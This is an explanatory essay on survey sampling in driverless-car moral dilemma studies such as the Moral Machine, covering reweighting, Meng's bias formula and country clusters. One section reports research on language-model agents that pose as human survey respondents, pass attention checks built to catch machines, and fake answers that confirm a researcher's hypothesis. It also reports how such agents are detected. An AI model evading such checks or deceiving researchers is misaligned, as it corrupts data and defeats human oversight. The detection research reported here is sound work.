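A survey can measure a level, such as the share of people who approve of sacrificing the passenger, or an effect, such as how much approval rises when the car would save ten people instead of one. An unrepresentative sample can give an accurate estimate of the effect even when its estimate of the level is wrong.

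Suppose that 80% of people under 50 approve of the sacrifice when it saves ten pedestrians and 40% approve when it saves one, and that the figures for older people are 50% and 10%. Suppose also that 90% of the workers are under 50, compared with half of the public. Approval would then be 77% for saving ten and 37% for saving one among the workers, and 65% and 25% among the public. Surveying only the workers would overstate the public's approval by 12 points in each case, but saving ten pedestrians instead of one would raise approval by 40 points in both groups.

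The effect carries over because young and old react to the number of lives in the same way. Now suppose older people ignore the number, as Ruth does, and half of them approve in both cases. The effect would then be 36 points among the workers but only 20 among the public. An effect carries over only if the traits that make the sample unusual have little to do with how people react to the change in the question.

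Baker and colleagues doubted this kind of assumption, but researchers have since tested it by running the same experiments on different samples. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, compared 20 experiments run on both MTurk and a national sample of Americans, and found considerable similarity in the effects. Coppock (2019), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, reached the same conclusion from 15 replications. He also found that different kinds of people within each sample reacted in much the same way, which explains why the make-up of the sample mattered so little.

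This is good evidence that MTurk experiments on Americans often apply to other Americans, but it mainly covers political and social questions rather than crash dilemmas, and it doesn't extend to other countries. It gives the most support to findings from random assignment. Bonnefon and colleagues report two results close to the kind that tends to transfer. Approval rose with the number of lives that could be saved in their second survey, and people were more willing to accept a legally required sacrifice by an algorithm than by a human driver.

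The gap between approving and buying is harder to classify. The same people answered both questions, so a sample that overstates both could still get the difference roughly right. Most people in any sample would probably rather not buy a car that might kill their own child. The size of the gap is less certain, because young people on low pay may not be looking to buy a new car.

Machine ethics often needs absolute levels of approval, because a designer has to choose one rule and a government has to decide whether the public will tolerate it. Knowing that approval rises by 40 points when more lives are at stake does not show whether it rises to 45% or 85%. The warning about regulation also depends on absolute levels, because working out whether a law would cause more deaths than it prevents requires knowing how many actual buyers it would put off and for how long. A median of 21 out of 100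 among MTurk workers is a weak basis for that estimate.

Some levels are still robust enough to be useful. Approval in the first survey was 76%, so the sample would have to overstate approval by more than 26 points for the true figure to be a minority. Opt-in polls usually have smaller errors than that when compared with official figures. The published confidence interval, from 69% to 82%, covers only random error.

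### Careless answers and false identities

Even a sample with the right mix of people can give poor data if respondents don't read the questions. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, compared MTurk, Prolific, undergraduates and two commercial services, Qualtrics and CloudResearch. They counted respondents as high-quality if their answers were meaningful rather than just noise. People on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than the others to pass attention checks, follow instructions, remember what they had read and work slowly enough to have read it. Each high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on MTurk, although MTurk seems cheap.

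Random clicking distorts effects as well as levels, because a question's wording makes no difference to someone who isn't reading it. If a fifth of workers click at random, a true effect of 40 points will appear as 32. Researchers can remove people who fail an attention check, as Bonnefon and colleagues did, but one easy question catches only some careless workers. Strict checks may also remove people who read slowly or speak English as a second language, whose moral views the researchers wanted to include.

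Other respondents lie about who they are. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Leib Litman, a psychologist and co-founder of CloudResearch. He found networks of people who exchanged advice on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts in which they bought and sold MTurk worker numbers. Many of the respondents researchers had taken for bots were people abroad who knew little English. In a survey of what Americans want from driverless cars, such respondents are outside the target population and may not understand the questions.

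### Answers written by machines

Workers can now have a language model answer a survey for them without the researcher knowing. In the first widely cited estimate, from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked MTurk workers to summarise texts and concluded that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. Chatbots summarise well and people find the task tedious, so this is weak evidence of how many workers would use a model for multiple-choice questions on moral dilemmas. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports a later finding by the same researchers that up to 24% of workers on a crowdsourced task used a model even after being asked not to.

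In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that uses a language model to complete whole surveys without human help. The program gives the model a persona with an age, income, education and home state, and a record of its earlier answers to keep new ones consistent. It imitates a person's reading speed and mouse movements and types its answers one key at a time, with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. The instructions for one question were to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if a language model, and the program typed 17 every time.

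Westwood's tests show that a model can pass for a survey respondent, but they don't measure how often this happens, and he acknowledges that nobody has a precise figure. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that warnings like his mix up three situations: a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, a program that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and a program that runs its own account on a platform for months without detection. Westwood demonstrated only the second. The third is much harder, because platforms such as Prolific track devices and behaviour across many surveys. The distinction is useful, even though one of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

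Several groups have since tried to measure how often survey answers come from AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded what people copied and pasted. They suspected anyone who copied a question and pasted in a long outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for programs that complete the whole survey. They first gave 12 candidate tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that people rarely failed and agents often failed. These included checks for inhuman typing and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a third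 study, which Prolific funded and which used the company's own detection tool.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of using AI for at least one written answer | 8% of 50 | 84% of 49 |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed any of five tests for AI agents | 6% of 200 | 41% of 100 |
| Prolific's study, in Retraction Watch | Responses that Prolific's tool flagged as probably not human | Under 1% of about 4,800, across 12 firms | About 16% of 400 |

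The three MTurk figures differ partly because they measure different things. Pasting one answer from a chatbot is easier than having a program complete the whole survey, so more people probably do it. Prolific's study also recruited only workers with high approval ratings, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Xu and Malkin required a rating above 98% and still suspected five workers in six.

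None of these figures is a direct count of machines. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 2.4% of people who took the survey in person also failed a test. The rate on Prolific was not clearly higher, while rates on the other platforms were between 9% and 20%. Prolific's tool made no mistakes on 124 human responses, but a tool that wrongly flags 2% of people could pass a trial of that size, so a rate below 1% may include no AI agents. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the tool because the company has not released it. Andrew Gordon, who led that study and works for Prolific, thinks the flagged MTurk responses came mostly from older, cruder bots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while real chatbots did better than people on the same questions.

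The most alarming figure for LLM use on Prolific, 45%, is best read as an upper limit. The 2025 version of the "LLM pollution" paper described "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of one laboratory's submissions. The later version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, gives 45% as the share of people in a Prolific pilot study who copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. People also copy text to look up a word, and Xu and Malkin saw at least one copy or paste in about 31% of their responses, many of which they did not consider suspicious.

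Together, the studies suggest that fully automated respondents were uncommon on Prolific by 2026, and that MTurk had become unreliable by 2025, only partly because of AI. About 41% of Xu and Malkin's MTurk respondents had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together. The respondents Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI also did worse on a simple comprehension question, which 67% answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots can easily answer such questions, so these respondents may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves.

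Simple measures against AI use had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and none appeared to, but only four people appeared to in the group they did not ask. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk mainly produced worse answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Fast completion is no longer a useful warning sign, because the suspected AI users took longer than everyone else.

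Answers to moral questions are just as vulnerable to this contamination. Zhang and colleagues ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After they removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell by nearly half, to 1.22, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. But some of the removed responses may have come from real people who use AI for surveys and see nothing wrong with it, in which case the removal also excluded sincere moral opinions.

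Westwood found that his program could also distort experiments. It could infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it, which would create an effect where none exists. Only one agent evaded all of the tests run by Zhang and colleagues, and its designer knew the tests in advance. That agent took more than 22 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. The expense would deter people from using such agents on a large scale to earn money, but not a company or government that wants to change the result.

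How much to trust a survey therefore depends partly on its date. Bonnefon and colleagues collected their answers seven years before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots did not write them, though the sample may have other flaws. A moral survey that used MTurk in 2025 needs much stronger evidence that its answers came from people. MTurk's closure will not entirely remove the problem, because many of its workers had already begun moving to rival platforms, and those who made a living from false answers can try to move too.

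## What reweighting can and cannot repair

Survey researchers usually adjust a lopsided sample. If it has too many men, they can count each man a little less and each woman a little more until the proportions match the population. This is called reweighting or post-stratification, and it requires no new respondents. The Moral Machine team reweighted the responses of its American visitors and found that most results hardly changed. How reassuring that is depends on what reweighting can change.

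### Correcting for one trait

About 70% of the people who filled in the Moral Machine's survey were male and 28% were female, so women made up 28.6% of those two groups combined. Women were about 6 percentage points more likely than men to spare female characters. If, for example, women spared the female side in 60% of their choices and men in 54%, the average across both groups would be 55.7%. Counting each woman as 1.75 people and each man as 0.7 would give the sexes equal influence and raise the average to 57%.

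Correcting a very large imbalance therefore moves the result by 1.3 points, or 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The levels of 60% and 54% are invented, but other levels with the same gap would give the same shift. The shift is the change in the women's share (21.4 points) multiplied by the gap between the sexes (0.06). For the same correction to move the result by 10 points, men and women would have to differ by 47 points.

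Reweighting also increases random error, in this case by about 11%, because the result depends more heavily on a minority of the sample. That increase is trivial with hundreds of thousands of respondents, but random error matters more when a group is very rare in the sample. If 20 people have to represent 1% of the country in a sample of 100,000, each of them counts 50 times, and a few careless clicks can noticeably change the estimate for their group.

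Reweighting a sample to correct its balance on one trait can worsen its balance on another. The women on the site tended to be younger than the men, so giving every woman more weight would also have given more influence to young people, who were already overrepresented. Analysts therefore divide the sample into cells, each a combination of traits, such as women in their forties with a degree and a middle income. They then weight each cell to match its share of the population.

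### The Moral Machine's American correction

Awad and colleagues reweighted the responses of visitors from the United States who had completed the survey. They divided these visitors into 300 cells, using six age bands, two sexes, five income levels and five levels of education. They took the true proportions from 15 million records in the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. The comparison confirmed that young people and men were overrepresented among the site's American visitors.

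The census records covered all 300 cells, but the Moral Machine had respondents in only 280. The team dropped the other 20, which held less than 4% of the people in the census records. They then recalculated the nine effects, weighting each respondent by their cell's share of the census records divided by its share of the Moral Machine sample.

Reweighting made little difference to eight of the nine preferences, and the five strongest stayed in the same order. It had a larger effect on the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. This was one of the weakest preferences worldwide, so a modest shift matters more. It also concerns the conflict between people inside the car and people outside it, which Bonnefon and colleagues had identified as the main obstacle to selling cars that minimise casualties.

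The team used the correction only as a check. Its headline results do not weight visitors by age, sex or any other personal trait, partly because correcting the data for the other 129 countries in the study would have required comparable census data for each. Even the American correction leaves people out. Reweighting cannot include Ruth, who is over the age limit of 75, and the researchers also discarded people whose education was vocational training or "other".

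### Why a small change is weak reassurance

The two-group example suggests why the results barely change when the sample is reweighted to resemble the US population. Reweighting can change a result only to the extent that the traits in the weights are related to the answers, and Awad and colleagues had already found that answers differed little by age, sex, income and education. A correction based on those traits was therefore unlikely to do much, even if the sample was badly biased, so the small change doesn't show that the sample was good enough.

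Any bias from traits not used in the weighting remains in the result. Awad and colleagues say that weighting assumes participants resemble the non-participants in the same cell. They call this a strong assumption and say that their analysis cannot establish what a representative sample would have shown.

To see how reweighting can fail, suppose that 30% of young men are driverless-car enthusiasts, and that 80% of these enthusiasts want the car to swerve to save more people, compared with half of other young men. The true figure for young men is then 59%, but if only enthusiasts visit the website, it will record 80%. Weighting young men down to their correct share of the population reduces their influence on the overall result but leaves the estimate for young men at 80%.

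Reweighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose that 60% of young visitors to the website favour swerving, as do 60% of young people in general. Few older people play games about driverless cars, and those who do are unusual for their age, with 70% favouring swerving compared with 40% of all older people. If the population is half young and half old, the true figure is 50%. A sample that is 90% young gives 61%. Reweighting the older group to half of the total moves the estimate further from the truth, to 65%, because it gives more weight to visitors who do not represent their age group.

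Religion is the most obvious omission from the American weights. The Moral Machine survey asked about religious and political views, and religiosity had some of the largest effects of any trait. If American visitors were, say, half a standard deviation less religious than Americans as a whole, correcting for that difference would move the results for sparing humans over pets and for sparing people who cross legally by about 4 points each. That is a larger change than equalising the sexes made in the earlier example. The American Community Survey does not ask about religion or politics, so the team would have needed population figures from another source.

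Interest in technology is even harder to correct for. It probably influenced who visited the site, and it could also influence how much people trust a car to choose whom to hit. No census records how many Americans are curious about driverless cars, so researchers have no official figure to weight the sample towards.

### Filling thin cells with a model

To handle cells with few people or none, pollsters often use multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP. The analyst first fits a model that predicts people's answers from their traits. The model's estimate for each cell combines the answers in that cell with those from similar cells. If a cell contains four people who all spared the young, the raw figure is 100%, but four people are too few to make it reliable. If the figure in similar cells is about 75%, the model will give an estimate not far above that. A cell with 4,000 people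 would keep an estimate close to its own average. The analyst then averages the estimates for all the cells, weighting each by its population share.

With MRP, the Moral Machine team could have kept the 20 empty cells and divided the sample more finely, for instance by state. But MRP estimates the opinions of missing people from those of similar people who took part, so it relies on the same assumption as ordinary reweighting. It works best when a known trait strongly predicts the answer, as past votes do in election polling. Researchers who study crash dilemmas have no comparable trait, since none of those in the Moral Machine survey predicts the answers well.

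### How much a small bias costs

If weighting leaves some bias behind, the next thing to know is how much damage that bias does in a very large sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much people differ. For a yes/no question that divides the population evenly, σ is 0.5. The important term is ρ, the correlation across the whole population between taking part and giving a particular answer. It is zero if people who would say yes and people who would say no are equally likely to take part.

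The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people came to be in the sample. If everyone in the population is assigned a 1 for taking part or a 0 for not taking part, the sample average minus the population average equals the covariance between these numbers and people's answers, divided by f. Rewriting the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations gives the formula. It assumes that people's recorded answers are their real ones, so it leaves out the additional errors caused by random tapping and badly designed questions.

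The survey firm from the first section provides a simple test of the formula. It invited 1,000 people who were evenly divided on swerving, and a fifth of those in favour and a tenth of those against replied. Treating the 1,000 as the whole population, f is 0.15 and ρ is 0.14. The formula gives an error of 0.14 × 2.38 × 0.5, or about 0.17, which is the difference between the two-thirds support the firm reported and the true figure of one half.

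Meng also converts the bias into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average. It is approximately f / (1 − f) divided by ρ². The firm's 150 answers gave an estimate about as accurate as one from nine randomly sampled people.

The same calculation can be done for the Moral Machine, but only with an invented value for ρ. The largest national sample had 448,125 participants. Neither the published article nor Rahwan's reporting summary names the country, but it is probably the United States, which the team lists among the most heavily represented. If the country has 250 million adults, f is about 0.0018. If ρ is 0.005 and each participant answers one yes/no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the 448,125 answers would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 72 people.

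The estimate would be wrong by about 6 percentage points. An analyst who treated the participants as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.15 points, about 40 times too small. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because a bigger sample makes researchers more confident in a wrong answer.

Nobody has measured this correlation for the Moral Machine. The value of 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of a large online survey before the 2016 US presidential election, most of whose respondents came from opt-in panels. Once the votes were in, the true result was known, and the correlation between taking part and reporting a plan to vote for Donald Trump worked out at about −0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be worth about 400 random ones. But willingness to admit supporting Trump may have little in common with willingness to play a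 game about car crashes. Other values of ρ give very different results for the same 448,125 people:

| Assumed correlation | Error on an evenly divided question | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.2 points | about 1,800 people |
| 0.005 | 5.9 points | about 72 people |
| 0.01 | 11.8 points | about 18 people |
| 0.02 | 23.6 points | 4 or 5 people |

Researchers cannot tell from the sample alone which row is right. Estimating ρ requires comparing people who took part with people who did not, and the data include only people who took part. If researchers could calculate ρ from the sample, they could also calculate the exact error and subtract it.

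These correlations are tiny mainly because so few people took part. In the example, about 18 adults in every 10,000 visited the site. A correlation of 0.005 means that roughly 20 in 10,000 of those who would say yes took part, compared with 16 in 10,000 of those who would say no. The first group was about 27% more likely to visit. That difference is not trivial, and it seems quite possible for a website that spread through Reddit and YouTube.

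Self-selection threatens some results more than others. Worldwide, 53% of choices were for staying on course, so that majority could have arisen because people with that preference were slightly more likely to visit. The preference for the young is much safer. Visitors spared the younger side in about 75% of their choices. If each person always chose the same way and the public were evenly divided, people who favour the young would have to be three times as likely to visit as people who favour the old. That much self-selection would be remarkable. It is easier to imagine that self-selection raised a true figure of 65% or 70% to 75%.

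### When population size matters

Meng also derives his Law of Large Populations from the formula. If ρ stays the same, the error grows relative to the usual standard error in proportion to the square root of the population. With ρ at 0.005, the estimate would be 79 standard errors from the truth for a country of 250 million adults, and between 3 and 4 for a country of 500,000.

This result depends heavily on ρ staying the same. When the firm invited 10 million people instead of 1,000, it still found two-thirds support, because those in favour were still twice as likely to reply. If people's relative willingness to take part stays constant instead, the error in percentage points does not depend on population size.

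A sample of 99% of a population is almost free of error, but the improvement comes very late as samples grow. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes the contrary intuition that big samples should get steadily better as they approach 99%. By Meng's calculation, answers from half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than 400 random ones if the correlation were 0.05. The Moral Machine's largest national sample covers less than a fifth of 1% of the adults in the example.

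Weighting can help by reducing ρ. Because the effective sample size is inversely proportional to the square of ρ, cutting ρ by a fifth would raise the 72 people in the example to about 112. But uneven weights also magnify the effect of any remaining bias. With weights as uneven as those in the two-group example, the figure would fall back to about 92. To match a random sample of the same size, weighting would have to bring ρ down to around 0.00006. Meng doubts this is achievable for large populations, because researchers have to estimate the weights and their estimates contain errors.

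### What happened when researchers could check

Bradley and colleagues, including Meng, applied the same formula to vaccine surveys, whose estimates could be checked against official records. The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 points even after it was weighted to match the country's adults by age and sex. Another large survey, from the US Census Bureau, was also weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. The much smaller Ipsos panel, which recruits by address, was weighted too, and its error was only about 4 points.

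This is strong evidence that sensible demographic weights can leave a large error, but it does not show that the Moral Machine has an error of similar size. The vaccine surveys estimated a level, while the website's main results are effects, which often carry over better from unusual samples. Meng makes a related point, that the same data can be good for one purpose and useless for another. For an AMCE, the relevant correlation is between visiting the site and how strongly a person reacts to age or the number of lives. This correlation could be much smaller than the one for a yes/no opinion.

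A probability sample that answered the same dilemmas could settle some of this. None of the crash-dilemma surveys described so far used one, and the follow-up survey in Bigman and Gray's *life and death decisions* also drew its 843 American participants from an online panel. Such a study would not have to be large. If 1,000 Americans each judged one age dilemma, the margin of error for the age effect would be about 0.06, which is enough to distinguish the website's worldwide figure of 0.49 from a true value of 0.35, though not from one of 0.45. Comparing the answers with those of the site's American visitors would also give a first estimate of the missing correlation.

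Some of the people selected would refuse to take part, so this benchmark would have its own bias. But a small survey's wide margin of error offers some protection. Meng calculates that a standard 95% interval will contain the true value at least half the time if the bias is less than twice the standard error. With millions of answers, even a slight bias exceeds that limit.

The random sample could also supply the population figures that the census lacks. If researchers asked its members how religious they were and how much driverless cars interested them, they could weight the website's visitors to match. They would still be assuming that visitors resembled non-visitors with the same traits, but the assumption would be more plausible if those traits included religiosity and interest in driverless cars.

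## Country differences in the Moral Machine data

The Moral Machine team reweighted only its American visitors, but half of the study's analyses compare countries. Awad and colleagues found that people in culturally similar countries tended to choose similarly, and take this as a sign that the data are sound even though visitors selected themselves. But if self-selection skewed the sample differently in different countries, some of the apparent moral differences will be differences in who played.

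### From internet addresses to three clusters

The website estimated each visitor's location from their IP address, so a Brazilian student playing in Berlin counted as a visitor from Germany. The team kept the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 participants and calculated the nine AMCEs for each.

The smallest sample had 101 people. At the site's average of 17 decisions per visitor, they would supply roughly 260 choices about age. The AMCE for age would have a margin of error of about ±0.1, while the national figures ranged only from roughly 0.3 to 0.64. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, found in the project's open data that the two highest figures belonged to Guernsey and Réunion. Small samples tend to produce the most extreme results by chance, though people on these islands may also favour the young more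 strongly.

The researchers then converted each AMCE to a z-score by subtracting the average for all 130 countries and dividing by the standard deviation. A country that scores 1 on sparing females is one standard deviation above the average country. This gives all nine attributes equal influence, even those on which countries differ little. The AMCE for staying on course ranged only from about 0 to 0.1, while the one for sparing humans over pets ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. After the conversion, a difference of a few hundredths in the first counts for as much as about a tenth in the second.

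Each country had nine scores, and the team measured the distance between any two countries by squaring the nine differences, adding the squares and taking the square root. The team then grouped the countries by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each country in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups, until one group contains every country. The result is a tree of nested groups, and cutting it near the top gives three large clusters.

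| Cluster | Typical members | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | Stronger preference for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preferences for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and places with French ties | Stronger preferences for the young, females, the fit and people of higher status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

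The clusters gave about the same weight to sparing pedestrians over passengers and to sparing people who cross legally.

The method would produce a tree even from random numbers, so Awad and colleagues checked theirs against outside data. They cut the tree into nine clusters and compared these with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which charts national values. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, a far higher share than in 1,000 random groupings. The Scandinavian countries ended up close together, as did many English-speaking ones.

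Some groupings in the nine-group version are harder to explain, such as Brazil with Russia and Poland, Vietnam with Britain and the United States, and France with Hungary and Slovakia. The choice of three clusters is also less well supported than it looks on the map. With fewer than ten groups, a different rule for merging countries always did better than the team's on one of two statistical measures of how compact and separate the groups were.

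Language could have created some of the clusters, since people in France and its former colonies may have used the same French version. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only choices visitors made from the pictures, without opening the written descriptions. The clusters changed little, but most of the changes involved countries with French ties. Spain also stayed in the Western cluster, apart from Spanish-speaking Latin America, so a shared language was not enough to put countries in the same cluster.

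### Links with culture, law and inequality

The team next looked for national characteristics that were associated with particular preferences. It used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the order of countries on one scale matches their order on another.

Of these characteristics, individualism correlated most strongly with visitors' preferences. In individualistic cultures, people expect to look after themselves and their immediate families, while in collectivist ones they expect support from a wider group in return for loyalty. Visitors from more individualistic countries had stronger preferences for sparing the larger group (a correlation of 0.50), humans over pets (0.47) and the young (0.43). Awad and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist cultures favour the young less because they are expected to show older people more respect.

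Preferences also varied with a country's score on the World Bank's rule of law index, which measures how far people trust and obey the country's rules and institutions. The correlation between this score and the preference for sparing people who cross legally was 0.30. A country one standard deviation higher on the index had an AMCE for legality about 3.4 percentage points higher. Visitors from richer countries were also less inclined to spare jaywalkers. One explanation is that people who grow up with weak institutions often see others break rules and are more tolerant of it.

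In countries with more unequal incomes, visitors more strongly preferred to spare executives over homeless people. In countries where women do better in health and survival, they more strongly preferred to spare females over males. The health and survival index combines life expectancy with the sex ratio at birth, which reflects how many girls are missing because of infanticide or sex-selective abortion. Awad and colleagues report that these results held after they controlled for several other factors, but they do not claim to know the causes. The links are modest, since a rank correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in countries' ranks.

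In a broader test, Awad and colleagues measured how far each country's nine Moral Machine scores were from those of the United States. They compared this with the country's cultural distance from the United States, which researchers had calculated from many questions in the World Values Survey. The two distances had a correlation of 0.49. The link remained in a regression on 65 countries that controlled for physical distance, but cultural and physical distance together explained only 18% of the variation in the distance between scores.

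Random error may have inflated this correlation. Error in a country's scores makes it look further from the United States on average, even if its people answer as Americans do. If culturally distant countries had fewer visitors, which seems likely, their scores would contain more error, so they would look more morally distant than they are.

### Do the patterns validate the data?

Awad and colleagues say that the correlations support the website's external validity, meaning that its results apply beyond the people who took part. Their argument has some merit, because neither random clicking nor teenagers' joke answers would have put Norway next to Denmark. The choices must contain some real information about where people live.

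But the same patterns could appear if different kinds of people took part in different countries. Wealth, education and internet access often differ between countries that also differ in culture. A sample that drew on the general public in Sweden and on a small urban elite in a poorer country could produce an apparent moral difference between the countries even if the two publics agreed.

The team raises this possibility for income inequality, noting in its supplement that people of higher status may be overrepresented in the sample, "especially in countries with high income inequality". Suppose that in two countries, wealthy people spare the executive in 70% of their choices and everyone else in 62%, a gap close to the largest effect the team found for any personal trait. If wealthy people make up 20% of visitors in the more equal country and 70% in the less equal one, the AMCEs for status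 will be 0.27 and 0.35. People in the less equal country will seem to value status more, although people of the same income have the same preferences in both.

The difference of 0.08 is about a quarter of the range across all countries, and producing it required a very lopsided sample. Income alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. Traits that the survey did not measure, such as time spent on international websites, could also contribute.

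Language is one reason to expect such differences. The site's ten languages did not include Indonesian, Turkish or Vietnamese, so visitors from those countries had to use a foreign language or rely on the pictures. They were therefore probably more educated and internationally minded than their compatriots, which might be why Vietnam was grouped with Britain and the United States. Awad and colleagues say that translation helped them reach more representative samples of people who speak only their national language.

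Self-selection could also hide real differences between countries. Students in Tokyo and Toronto who play the same viral game may have more in common with each other than with their grandparents. "The Moral Machine Experiment" attributes the weaker preference for sparing the young in collectivist countries to respect for older relatives, but hardly any visitors were old. An elderly Japanese woman might hold that norm much more strongly than the young men who answered from her country.

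The measures the team used for comparison have their own sampling problems. The individualism scores come largely from surveys of IBM employees. If country differences among these employees match those among visitors to a website about driverless cars, that is weak evidence about farmers or pensioners. The World Values Survey is a better benchmark because it aims to cover each country's whole population.

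Comparing only visitors of the same age, sex and education would partly test whether the clusters reflect differences in the samples. If the clusters still appeared, differences in those traits could not be the cause. Until this is done, the three clusters are best read as rough regional tendencies among young internet users, and they give little support to claims about how one country differs from its neighbour.

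### How standardised scores mislead

The project's public site lets people click on a country and see its preferences, using a different scale from the one in the cluster analysis. For each attribute, the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

The United States scores 0.68 for sparing the larger group, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's zero marks the weakest preference among the 117 countries on the site, not indifference to how many people died. Japan's raw AMCE was 0.374, according to Ng and Kasneci, which means that Japanese visitors saved the larger group in about 69% of their choices. Visitors from each of the 130 countries in the full dataset favoured the larger group on balance.

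The highest national figures on Awad and colleagues' charts of this preference are around 0.60, which allows a rough conversion for the other countries. All the raw figures below except Japan's are estimates from this conversion.

| Country | Score on the public site | Raw AMCE | Choices that saved the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | about 0.53 | about 76% |
| Mexico | 0.53 | about 0.49 | about 75% |
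| China | 0.21 | about 0.42 | about 71% |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.374 | about 69% |

The gap between the United States and Japan spans two-thirds of the site's scale but amounts to only about 8 percentage points in people's choices.

A country's score also depends on which other countries are in the ranking. Ng and Kasneci could reproduce the site's age scores only by leaving out Guernsey and Réunion, which suggests that the site excludes them. Adding the two islands changes some other countries' scores by as much as 0.12.

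A score of 0.50 is halfway between the weakest and strongest country preferences. Ng and Kasneci, who use the scores as a benchmark for language models, mistakenly describe it as the median country's strength of preference. If five countries had AMCEs of 0.37, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.60, the median country, at 0.52, would score 0.65.

Scores on different attributes are not comparable either. The scale gives every attribute the same range, so a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of about 0.05 in the AMCE for staying on course and about 0.2 in the AMCE for sparing humans over pets. Anyone deciding how a car should behave needs the raw figures, because the scores do not show whether most people in a country favour a choice.

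### Three ways to average the world

Another problem with the study's worldwide figures is how much each country should count. The AMCE of 0.49 for age pools everyone's decisions, so each country counts in proportion to the number of decisions made there. The largest national sample supplied about a fifth of the participants. The main alternatives are to weight countries equally or by population.

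Weighting countries by population instead of by number of visitors can change which preference is stronger, as well as the size of each. Suppose the world consists of Arden, which has 10 million people and 90,000 visitors to the site, and Belmar, which has 90 million people and 10,000 visitors. The AMCE for sparing the young is 0.60 in Arden and 0.30 in Belmar. The AMCE for sparing people who cross legally is 0.30 in Arden and 0.40 in Belmar.

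| Countries count by | Weight of Arden | Weight of Belmar | World AMCE for age | World AMCE for legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 90% | 10% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Country | 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Population | 10% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Age looks nearly twice as important as the law when the answers are counted by visitors, but the law comes first when the same answers are counted by population.

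Weighting countries by their number of visitors is the hardest to defend as a description of the world, because a country gets more influence if the link happened to spread there. Equal weights might suit a treaty in which each state has one vote, and weighting by population fits the idea that every person counts once. But population weights can rely most heavily on the smallest samples. Each visitor from Belmar would represent 9,000 people, compared with about 111 for each visitor from Arden. If Belmar's few visitors are an urban elite, the "world" preference will mostly reflect that elite's views.

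### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

From June 2017, the website also had a Classic mode, which offered three versions of the trolley problem without driverless cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people from countries where at least 200 visitors had completed all three.

In each version, a man in blue sees a boxcar rolling towards five people. In Switch, he can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so they survive only because the one person's body stops the boxcar. In Footbridge, he can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path. The death is a side effect in Switch and a means of saving the others in Footbridge, which also requires physical force. In Loop, many people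 find it hard to decide whether the man intends the death or merely foresees it.

In all 42 countries, approval of acting was highest in Switch, lower in Loop and lowest in Footbridge, with averages across countries of 81%, 72% and 51%. An earlier project compared Switch and Loop in 19 countries and found a clear difference in only 11 of them, partly because some of its samples were tiny.

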